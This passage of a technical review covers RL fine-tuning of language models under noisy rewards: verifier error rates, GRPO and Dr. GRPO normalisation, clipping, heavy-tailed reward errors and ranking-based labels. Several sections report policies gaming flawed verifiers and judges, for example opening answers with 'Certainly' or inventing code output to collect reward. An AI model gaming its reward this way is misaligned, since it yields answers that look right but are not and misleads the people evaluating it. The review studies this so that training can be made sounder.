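where $\tilde g^{(1)}$ is the estimate from one sample. More samples shrink the variance but leave the bias untouched. A bias that is the same for every output has a gradient of zero and does no harm here. A bias in favour of long answers has a non-zero gradient, because the policy can collect more of it by writing longer answers.

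### Where averaging fails

The theorem's $1/K$ guarantee requires noise with finite variance, so it no longer applies when the tails are heavy enough to make the variance infinite. Milder heavy tails still make individual updates erratic. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* describes the tail with a parameter $\theta$, which is 2 for tails like those of a normal distribution and below 1 for heavy ones. The largest of $n$ errors can grow like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 multiplies this quantity by 1.4 when $\theta=2$ and by 4 when $\theta=\tfrac12$. A larger batch is therefore likely to contain a larger outlier, although averaging gives each outlier less weight.

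GRPO can also amplify noise when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight answers are equally good and a judge's scores for them differ only through noise of 0.01. The division turns those differences into advantages of around 1, as large as if the answers had differed in quality by ten points. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument for arbitrary scalar rewards and finds that dropping the division improved training when rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference with exact right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the gradient's error under this normalisation. For a given amount of noise, the bound doubles whenever a prompt's reward variance halves, so prompts whose answers get similar rewards have the noisiest updates.

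Reusing samples also weakens the averaging. The PPO configuration described earlier makes four passes over each batch, so the error in each score is repeated in four updates, whereas the errors in four fresh scores would partly cancel. The problem is worse when a trainer stores the scores or uses an answer key with mistakes, because the same errors then recur in every epoch.

### Right-or-wrong rewards and the sign of J

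A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 can't make zero-mean errors. A mistake on a right answer always lowers its score, and a mistake on a wrong answer always raises it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether such mistakes only slow learning down or can change where it ends. Their analysis depends on two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Their difference is

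$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

Right answers receive an average reward of TPR and wrong answers receive FPR, so $J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$ is the average difference in reward between them. A perfect verifier has $J=1$, one that flips 40% of its verdicts at random has $J=0.6-0.4=0.2$, and a coin toss has $J=0$. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the expected gradient is exactly $J$ times the gradient from a perfect verifier.

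For GRPO, let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. With small steps, large groups and no KL penalty, the simplest version of the model gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\alpha\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive. When $J>0$, wrong answers die out. When $J<0$, they take over, because the verifier pays more for them. At $J=0$ there is no systematic movement either way.

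Rad and colleagues conclude that when $J$ is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not the final outcome ("rate, not fate"). They estimate that $J=0.5$ roughly doubles the number of steps, but their equation implies that the delay can be much longer near the end of training. With 25% of verdicts flipped, $J$ is 0.5, and learning is half as fast as with a perfect verifier when half the answers are wrong, but nearly nine times slower when only 1% are wrong. Clean rewards are almost identical at that stage, so GRPO divides by a small $\sigma$, which speeds up learning. Noise keeps $\sigma$ large and prevents this speedup.

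Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 problems, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. To add noise, they flipped the unit-test verdicts at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each. The base model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved after training |
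|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning clearly changes around $J=0$. The evidence that noise only slows learning, without changing the final result, is weaker because the runs stopped after two epochs, before any noisy run had caught up with the clean one.

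The two rows with $J=0.3$ also differ, because false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to how fast errors vanish late in training, but their late-stage formula predicts better results for the verifier with no false negatives, which did worse. The early stage explains the difference better. For a prompt that the policy gets wrong 87% of the time, accepting 70% of wrong answers makes the observed rewards vary far more than rejecting 70% of right ones. The equation therefore predicts that the policy learns more than twice as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives.

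With a KL penalty, however, random flips lower the optimal policy's success rate, because they shrink the expected reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to $J$ while $\beta$ stays the same. In the earlier two-answer example, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ gave the better answer a probability of 99.98%. If a verifier flips 40% of verdicts, that probability falls to 65%, and more training does not raise it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for GRPO with a KL penalty. When $J$ is positive, training still improves on the reference model but settles at a strictly lower success rate than it would with clean rewards.

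*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reports that random flips caused losses of between 0.2 and 30.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, depending on the model. The runs had a fixed number of epochs and no ratio clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points, so the noise alone doesn't account for the whole loss. El Mansouri and colleagues also propose a correction that estimates the verifier's error rates and uses them to undo the shrinkage. It added up to 6.7 points on mathematics with existing reward models.

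### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

$J$ is a reliable guide only while the error rates stay fixed. When errors depend on what the policy writes, the policy can change those rates. Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing a certain word, and 1% of wrong answers contain that word. $J$ starts at 0.99. If all eight answers to a hard question are wrong and only one contains the word, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of about +2.6. As the word becomes more common, the false-positive rate climbs towards 1 and $J$ falls towards 0.

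In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built verifiers of this kind for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B against them. Moderate random flips mostly delayed learning. A verifier that rejected right answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. False positives were far more damaging. When the verifier accepted answers close enough to the right one, almost every answer earned full reward by about step 50, and accuracy stopped rising well short of the clean run.

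In Gupta and Joshi's experiments, two verifiers that accepted any answer containing a keyword had very different effects. When the keyword was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with the word and had no incentive to improve further, but it still mostly reasoned correctly. Its accuracy was 64.3%, against 85.6% with a clean verifier. When the keyword was "python", the model wrote Python-like code and then made up the output, which ruined its answers and left accuracy at 0.6%. The initial error rate would not have predicted this difference. In another test, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer caused collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides caused only a plateau, even though it made more errors.

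How much a keyword reduced accuracy depended on how much advantage it brought and how often the model used it before training. A keyword that the verifier rewarded only half the time brought too little advantage for the model to exploit it. Models also exploit judges that nobody has tampered with. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language-model judge in which 94% of the policy's outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:".

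### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

Two papers seem to give opposite answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report that training tolerates a good deal of noise. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, conclude that it doesn't, and that earlier findings of robustness are invalid.

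Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and evaluated it on 90 others. The reward was the fraction of tests passed. In the main experiment, they inverted the test results for all answers to a prompt together, with a fixed probability, drawing anew each time the prompt came up. The model trained without noise scored 0.890 on average over two late evaluations. Noise lowered the score by less than 1 percentage point at rates up to 20%, by about 2 points at 30%, and substantially from 40% upward. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for the change at 20% noise runs from a drop of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

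Inverting every reward in a group is a mild form of noise. It reverses every advantage in the group, so with noise rate $q$ the expected advantages are $(1-2q)$ times the clean ones. It also leaves a group with identical rewards at zero advantage, whereas flipping rewards separately can create nonzero advantages. If all eight answers to a prompt are right and the verifier rejects one by mistake, that answer gets an advantage of −2.6. At 10% noise, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.891 with whole groups inverted, to 0.864 with single answers inverted, and to 0.854 with single test results flipped. Most of these comparisons rest on only a few runs.

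Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with model judges. The policy peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and at 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the policy's performance then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. This is consistent with the policy having learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, though there was only one run per judge.

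Zhu and Kang criticize a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on supposedly wrong reference answers and still saw large gains. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a GPT-5 judge and manual inspection, and removed 16.4% of it because the "wrong" answers were right. They also reject modeling noise as random flips, as Lv and colleagues did when testing robustness in 2025. A rule-based verifier returns the same result every time, so a mistake in its answer key doesn't average out.

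Training on 12,769 problems whose reference answers really were wrong gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on clean data, and no better than training with a reward for correct answer formatting. With 10% wrong answers, accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With 50%, five modified algorithms were 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary GRPO on clean data, including a noise correction that had been given the true error rates.

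Zhu and Kang then examined natural errors in a task where models translate questions into database queries. They checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected 62% of them. Across five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the two papers mostly disagree because they study different kinds of noise. The difference matters because $J$ applies to each prompt separately. If the answer key for a question is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts one wrong one, so $J$ is negative for that question in every epoch, even if the average over all questions is high. Plesner and colleagues' noise reverses a prompt's rewards in one epoch but probably not in the next. The wrong keys in the mathematics data were also answers that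 the model had produced. The model matched them easily, and its average reward was 149% higher than with clean data.

At low noise rates, the results are closer than the papers' titles suggest. With 10% noise, Plesner and colleagues found a loss of 0.6 points and Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points, on different tasks. The contamination that Zhu and Kang found doesn't affect the experiments by Plesner and colleagues or Rad and colleagues, who injected noise into unit-test results. But the complaint that random flips are unrealistic applies to both, at least for deterministic verifiers. For a judge that samples its verdicts, like those in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, random flips are a more reasonable model.

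Some results fit neither account. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, and it reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where $J$ is 0.4 and the noise should only slow learning. Conversely, Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B purely random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Researchers still dispute the cause. The model may have already seen the test, since it could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so it is unclear how typical this family is.

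### From right-or-wrong rewards to large continuous ones

The theorem of Timor and colleagues applies directly to continuous rewards if the noise has finite variance, but the verifier studies do not. $J$, the results of El Mansouri and colleagues, and the experiments of Egashira and colleagues are all for binary rewards. Plesner and colleagues used fractions between 0 and 1, apart from a small penalty for badly formatted answers. None of these experiments included scores in the hundreds or thousands.

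Unlike random flips, zero-mean noise in a continuous reward doesn't shrink the expected difference between a good and a bad answer, so it doesn't move the optimum under a KL penalty. GRPO reintroduces some of this shrinkage because it divides by a standard deviation that includes the noise. If the noise variance equals the variance of the true reward, real differences end up about 0.71 times as large as they would without noise, while the KL penalty stays the same.

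Noise can be much more harmful in a continuous reward than in a binary one because a continuous score has no ceiling. A binary verifier gives a false positive a reward of 1, the same as a right answer. But if a continuous score gives a wrong answer 0 in 99% of cases and 1,000 in the rest, the wrong answer averages 10, ten times as much as a right answer that always scores 1. A 1% false-positive rate would be excellent for a binary verifier, so the tolerable noise rates from the verifier studies are a poor guide to rewards like this.

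*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that even a KL penalty may not help when reward errors have heavy tails. The result concerns errors tied to particular outputs, which training can make more likely. Suppose the reference model produces outputs with a mistaken reward of one million with probability $10^{-12}$, and the policy raises that probability to $10^{-3}$. Its expected reward rises by 1,000, but the outputs are no more useful. The KL divergence is only about $10^{-3}\times\log(10^{9})\approx0.02$, because 99.9% of the outputs are unaffected. Outputs with larger errors allow a larger gain at an even smaller divergence, as long as their probability under the reference model falls slowly enough as the error grows. With light-tailed errors, extreme rewards are so rare that reaching them requires too much divergence, and a moderate penalty can still lead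 to real improvement.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to outputs whose probability has risen by a large factor. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 13.8, so a penalty based on it would discourage the change. The paper tests this with artificial heavy tails and with token sequences chosen to fool the reward model. In these experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the training reward closer to a trusted reward than the KL penalty did.

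It is less clear how often the problem arises in practice. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They think future rewards may differ, since heavy tails are common in real-world quantities.

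## How far do normalising and clipping rewards solve the problem?

Normalising a reward can remove its offset and scale, and clipping can limit its tails, but neither can correct random errors. The methods in this section can create ties between outputs for the same prompt, but they never reverse the order of their scores. If noise wrongly gives one output the highest score, no other output will score higher after normalising or clipping.

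### What each method removes

The oldest methods use running statistics. *Reward scaling* divides each reward $r$ by $s$, the standard deviation of the rewards so far. *Running standardisation* also subtracts the running mean $\mu$. Many trainers then clip the result to a limit $\delta$:

$$r'=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{r-\mu}{s},\,-\delta,\,\delta\Big)$$

After PPO computes the advantages for a batch, *advantage normalisation* subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. This controls the size of the policy gradient, but the critic is still trained on unnormalised returns, and the KL penalty is still too small relative to large rewards. Normalising the reward before adding the penalty avoids both problems.

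*Bounded shaping* passes the reward through a curve that flattens out. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the sigmoid $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. For a reward model trained on comparisons, this is the predicted probability that people would prefer the policy's answer to the reference.

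| Method | Formula | Offset | Scale | Heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward scaling | $r/s$ | remains | removed | remain |
| Running standardisation | $(r-\mu)/s$ | removed if all prompts share it | removed | remain |
| Standardising and clipping | as above | removed if all prompts share it | removed | cut off |
| Advantage normalisation | $(A-\text{mean})/\text{std}$, over a batch | removed if all prompts share it | removed from the policy gradient only | remain |
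| Sigmoid shaping | $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ | removed for each prompt | remains | bounded |
| GRPO | $(r-\text{mean})/\text{std}$, over a group | removed for each prompt | removed for each prompt | bounded for the outlier, but they distort the rest of the group |

The sigmoid's result depends on the scale of the scores. A lead of 1 point over the reference answer gives a reward of 0.73. If all scores are multiplied by 100, that lead becomes 100 points and the reward is almost exactly 1, so it shows little more than which answer scored higher.

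### Standardising and clipping in PPO

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) lists nine details of a standard PPO implementation that the original PPO paper barely described, if at all. Two of them are scaling rewards and clipping them to a fixed range, usually ±5 or ±10. Engstrom and colleagues trained agents to control two simulated robots with every combination of four of the nine details, including reward scaling but not clipping, and tuned the learning rate for each combination. PPO needed reward scaling and two other details to reach its highest scores.

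Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five such tasks. Advantage normalisation made little difference. Normalising the critic's targets, as PopArt does, was crucial on two tasks, helped slightly on two and clearly hurt performance on the fifth. One would expect this pattern with Adam, which cancels the reward scale in the policy's updates, while the critic must still fit targets at that scale.

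Reward scaling had much less effect in language models. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) found that PPO training of a seven-billion-parameter model followed the same course with or without reward scaling. In their basic PPO runs, rewards rose and answers grew longer, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the answers better.

The disagreement with Engstrom and colleagues probably arises because training fails differently in the two settings. On a simulated robot, the reward is the goal, so anything that helps the agent collect more of it is an improvement. The language model was already collecting plenty of reward by exploiting patterns that the reward model scored too highly. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change which patterns are scored too highly.

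Standardising and clipping made Zheng and colleagues' runs more stable. One of the settings that worked for a time was $\delta=0.3$, which is very strict. If standardised rewards follow a normal distribution, 76% of them lie beyond ±0.3, so clipping gives most outputs one of two values, much like a good-or-bad label. Even then the warning signs kept rising, and only a KL penalty or an entropy term kept training stable for long. Their final recipe, PPO-max, standardises and clips the rewards, then adds a KL penalty.

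Fu and colleagues compared several reward treatments. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch, then had DeepSeek-V3 compare its answers with those of the starting model. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Reward used in training | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Running standardisation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
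| Rescaled to 0–1 by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid shaping | 70.8% |

Standardising and clipping the rewards failed as completely as leaving them unchanged, plausibly because the clipping limits are running values. As the policy learns to exploit the reward model, the mean reward rises and the limits rise with it, so the policy is still rewarded for even higher scores. The sigmoid has a fixed ceiling because it compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. In a separate test, capping the raw reward at a fixed value also reduced the exploitation, as did raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1. Rescaling to 0–1 has moving limits too, but it divides by the full range of scores, which is several times the standard deviation, so the KL penalty is larger relative to the reward.

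The sigmoid helped less with GRPO. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the sigmoid's benefit comes from keeping the critic stable.

### GRPO and a single huge score

Several complaints about PPO don't apply to GRPO, which has no critic and removes the offset and scale of each prompt's rewards. GRPO also adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of the reward, as *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) notes, so larger rewards don't weaken the penalty.

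A single extreme score is still a problem. Suppose eight outputs for one prompt score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1,000. The mean is 127.6 and the standard deviation is 329.7, so the outlier's advantage is

$$\frac{1000-127.6}{329.7}\approx 2.65$$

The other seven advantages lie between −0.39 and −0.37. Without the outlier, the outputs scoring 0 and 6 would have had advantages of −1.5 and +1.5. The outlier shrinks the gap between their advantages from 3 to 0.018, so GRPO discourages the second-best output almost as strongly as the worst.

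*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens in general. In a group of $G$ outputs, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for eight outputs. As one score grows without limit, its advantage approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$, all the others approach $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$, and the differences between the others vanish. The policy therefore learns almost nothing about how the others compare. It learns mainly to favour the output with the huge score, which is reasonable only if that score is correct and not a grading mistake.

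Clipping advantages to ±1 after dividing by the standard deviation would cut the outlier's advantage from 2.65 to 1, but it would leave the other seven as close together as the division had made them.

### Nearly equal scores, and why Dr. GRPO drops the division

When all the scores are close, as in the earlier case of eight equally good answers, dividing by the standard deviation causes the opposite problem and exaggerates small differences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group that scores 0, 0.5 and 1 with one that scores 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The best answer gets an advantage of 1.22 in both groups, though its lead in the second is a tenth as large. *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (2025), which is about training image generators, gives an example where the standard deviation is 0.0008,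 so a score only 0.0008 above the mean gets an advantage of 1.

Dividing rewards by each prompt's standard deviation also weakens the KL penalty on prompts whose scores barely differ, because it enlarges their rewards while $\beta$ stays the same. At a standard deviation of 0.0008, the penalty is in effect 1,250 times weaker than at a standard deviation of 1, so the policy is freer to drift from the reference model on these prompts than on others.

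*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its argument concerns right-or-wrong rewards. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so dividing by it gives the prompt a weight of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The weight is 2 when half the answers are right and about 10 when only 1% are. Very easy and very hard prompts therefore count for more than those in between, which the paper calls a difficulty bias. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, in large groups, GRPO in effect maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, while Dr. GRPO maximises the average of $p$. Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every prompt, but they weight prompts differently during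 training.

With small groups and right-or-wrong rewards, this bias is limited. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that in groups of up to 16, the standard deviation is at least 0.24 whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. Its maximum is 0.5, so dividing by it weights one mixed group at most about twice as heavily as another. This limit doesn't apply to continuous scores, because their standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero.

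The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that Dr. GRPO's advantage is the same, up to a constant factor, as that of RLOO, an older method that compares each output's reward with the average reward of the others. For eight outputs, RLOO's advantage is 8/7 times Dr. GRPO's.

Dr. GRPO drops the division, which brings back the problem of scale. In the eight-output example, the outlier's advantage becomes +872 and the others lie between −128 and −122. These are in the same proportions as in GRPO, which divides all eight by the same number. But the group now has far more weight in the batch, so one bad score can outweigh the other prompts instead of mostly affecting its own, as it does in GRPO.

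A compromise is to subtract the group mean and divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* found that this worked better than dividing by the group's own standard deviation, in tests on Qwen3 base models with four and eight billion parameters. This method preserves the difference between prompts with large gaps between scores and prompts with tiny ones, but it is still vulnerable to outliers. Suppose a batch has 128 groups of eight, each with a standard deviation of 2, and one score then changes to 1,000. The batch's standard deviation rises to about 29, and the advantages for every other prompt shrink about fifteenfold.

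### Does dropping the division help?

Experimental results conflict, partly because the experiments test different rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics and found that Dr. GRPO preserved accuracy while making wrong answers much shorter. Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by the length of each answer. This division reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer, so removing it is a more likely cause of the shorter answers than the change to reward normalisation.

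*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* better isolates the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, and uses detailed scores instead of right-or-wrong ones. Rewards rose faster and peaked higher without the division. However, the version without it multiplied all advantages by a fixed factor of 6, so the size of the updates may also have contributed to the difference.

Among small models, the effect of the division used to normalise rewards can depend on model size. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 85% accuracy without the normalising division and 60% with it. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 84% without it and 86% with it.

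The difficulty of the training problems also seems to matter. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* found that removing the division by the batch's standard deviation made training more stable on easy problems, where nearly all answers were right, but changed little on hard ones. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for the division. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it found that dividing by each prompt's standard deviation helped on a harder training set, and that the normalisation schemes ended up about equal when the model could already solve most problems. The papers disagree about whether the division is useful, but in both it did better on hard problems, relative to the alternatives, than on easy ones.

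In some experiments, the choice of normalisation made little difference. In the simulated control tasks of *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, GRPO's average scores with and without dividing by the group's standard deviation were within 0.003 of each other in all but one setting. In the two tasks where the spread of these standard deviations was measured, the 95th percentile was only about three times the 5th. Dividing by a nearly constant number acts like changing the learning rate. *SeeUPO* (2026) compared group and batch normalisation for models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Batch normalisation scored 63.6% and group normalisation 62.4% on one benchmark, and they scored 58.0% and 58.2% respectively on another.

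The case for dropping the division is therefore strongest when rewards are detailed scores that often differ only slightly within a group. With right-or-wrong rewards, there is less reason to expect that dropping it would help or hurt much.

### Medians and bounded advantages

Since a single score can distort a mean, a natural idea is to use the median. Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, replaces the group mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median:

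$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{median}(r)}{\mathrm{MAD}(r)+\varepsilon}$$

Kim's main concern is small groups. With only two or four outputs, the group mean is a poor estimate of the policy's average reward, so an output that is better than average can end up with a negative advantage. Kim measured how often this happens by comparing the signs from small groups with those from 128 outputs, and found fewer errors when the median replaced the mean. In a separate experiment, deliberately reversing 5% of the signs lowered accuracy by about four points.

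Qwen3-1.7B scored 78.9% on grade-school mathematics with ordinary GRPO and two outputs per prompt, and 83.5% with the median version. The scores were 81.3% and 84.0% with four outputs, and 84.5% and 84.6% with eight. The median version samples one extra output per prompt so that exactly one output is the median, and it leaves that output out of the update. In the two-output setting it therefore samples three outputs instead of two, which may explain part of the gain.

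The MAD works poorly when rewards only mark outputs as right or wrong. In an odd-sized group, more than half of the outputs then score exactly the median, so the MAD is zero and only the small constant $\varepsilon$ remains in the denominator.

A median also doesn't limit the outlier itself. In the eight-output example, the median is 3.5 and the MAD is 2. The seven ordinary outputs get sensible advantages, from −1.75 to +1.25, but the outlier gets +498. Li and colleagues prove that a robust centre can't solve this alone. If the divisor stays small, the outlier's advantage grows without limit, and if the divisor grows with the outlier, the differences between the others vanish. They therefore pass each distance $u$ from a robust centre through a bounded curve before dividing:

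$$\chi_\kappa(u)=\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}}$$

The curve is almost a straight line for small distances and never exceeds $\kappa$. The divisor is the root mean square of the curved values, so the outlier can no longer inflate it. The last row below uses a simplified version, with the median as the centre and $\kappa=3$.

| Method | Output scoring 0 | Output scoring 6 | Output scoring 1,000 |
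|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.39 | −0.37 | +2.65 |
| GRPO, then clipped to ±1 | −0.39 | −0.37 | +1.00 |
| Dr. GRPO | −128 | −122 | +872 |
| Median and MAD | −1.75 | +1.25 | +498 |
| Bounded curve around the median | −1.27 | +1.07 | +1.68 |

Li and colleagues tested the full method on 5,000 saved groups of 16 rewards, moving one reward in each group by 16 times the standard deviation of all the saved rewards. Ordinary normalisation kept 3.6% of the original differences between the other 15 outputs' advantages, a robust centre alone kept 3.5%, and the bounded version kept 52%.

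The gains in actual training were smaller. The baseline was GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips one probability ratio per output instead of one per token. With scores from a reward model, bounded advantages alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.0 point. A separate change to how GSPO averages the token ratios raised it by 2.2 points, and the two together raised it by 4.0, so most of the improvement needed the second change. These runs contained no artificial outliers, so they don't show how much the method would help with rewards as extreme as those in the stress test.

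### Better normalisation or a better reward model?

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes several measures used to stabilise NVIDIA's training of reasoning models. One was to standardise the rewards within each group of outputs and then apply the tanh function, which bounds every value between −1 and 1. In the eight-output example, tanh would reduce the outlier from 2.65 to 0.99 but leave the other seven at about −0.36. Like clipping after the division, it limits the outlier's influence but doesn't restore the lost differences among the other seven.

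With only a KL penalty, training a 7-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size stayed stable for 350 steps. Averaging the loss within each answer first, instead of over all tokens in the batch, extended this to 550 steps. Adding the reward shaping extended it to 950. The shaping raised the score on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, from 48.7 to 50.8, but lowered the style-adjusted score from 46.6 to 45.8, so it's unclear whether the longer training improved the answers.

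With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, the measures brought no clear gain. An 8-billion-parameter policy scored 90.0 on ArenaHard with all the measures and 91.0 without them. Wang and colleagues conclude that smaller reward models give noisier scores and that the measures are worth using only when training is unstable. The policies in the two tests also differed, so the size of the reward model may not fully explain the results. In a comparison using a single policy, however, its answers kept getting longer with the 7-billion-parameter reward model but stayed much more stable in length with the largest one.

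Developers can also try to prevent extreme scores when they train the reward model. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) add a penalty equal to the square of the batch's average score, multiplied by a constant. They describe it as a penalty on outliers, although the formula pushes every score in a batch by the same amount. The network's internal activations, which determine the scores, still varied less in size with the penalty. When they used an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained this way to train a policy with RLOO, the policy's answers on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 were 40% shorter than with an ordinary reward model, and its win rate was 7% higher.

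## What is kept and what is lost when rewards become rankings?

Ranking keeps the order of the scores and discards their size. If $f$ is any strictly increasing function, then

$$r_1>r_2\iff f(r_1)>f(r_2)$$

so replacing every score $r$ with $f(r)$ changes no comparison. Adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number are both increasing functions, so offset and scale have no effect on a ranking. The size of an outlier has no effect either, because some increasing function lowers 1,000 to 7 and leaves the scores from 0 to 6 alone. In the earlier group of eight outputs, the one that scored 1,000 ranks first, just as it would with a score of 7. The other seven keep their order, whereas GRPO gave them almost identical advantages. The function can even differ between prompts, because DPO only compares outputs for the same prompt.

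However, the wrong output still ranks first if the 1,000 is a grading mistake. If the score is correct, the ranking omits how much better that output was.

### Recipes for turning scores into labels

Most recipes start by sampling several outputs per prompt and scoring all of them. The most common recipe then pairs the best output with the worst. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example from a family of Japanese and English models. A model judge scored four answers per prompt from 1 to 10, and the developers kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. They set looser limits for safety prompts and ended up with 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model.

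Using all possible pairs gives far more data. Sixteen outputs make 120 pairs, but each output appears in 15 of them, so one bad score can spoil many labels at once. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, therefore consider all 120 pairs but keep only those for which

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i-r_j}{\tau}\right)>\eta$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature and $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\tau=1$, a threshold of 0.85 requires a gap of about 1.7 points. Their 10,300 prompts allowed 1.24 million pairs, of which thresholds of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 kept 12,795, 32,640 and 63,938. *Ada-RS* (2026) uses a softer filter, which keeps each pair with a probability that falls exponentially as its gap shrinks relative to the largest gap.

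A minimum gap makes the labels depend on scale again. When Khaki and colleagues lowered $\tau$ from 1.2 to 0.8, which has the same effect as multiplying every score by 1.5, the number of pairs rose from 16,160 to 63,796. Minimum gaps are therefore hard to compare across projects. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) requires 0.5 points and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) requires 1.0, but each uses its own scoring system.

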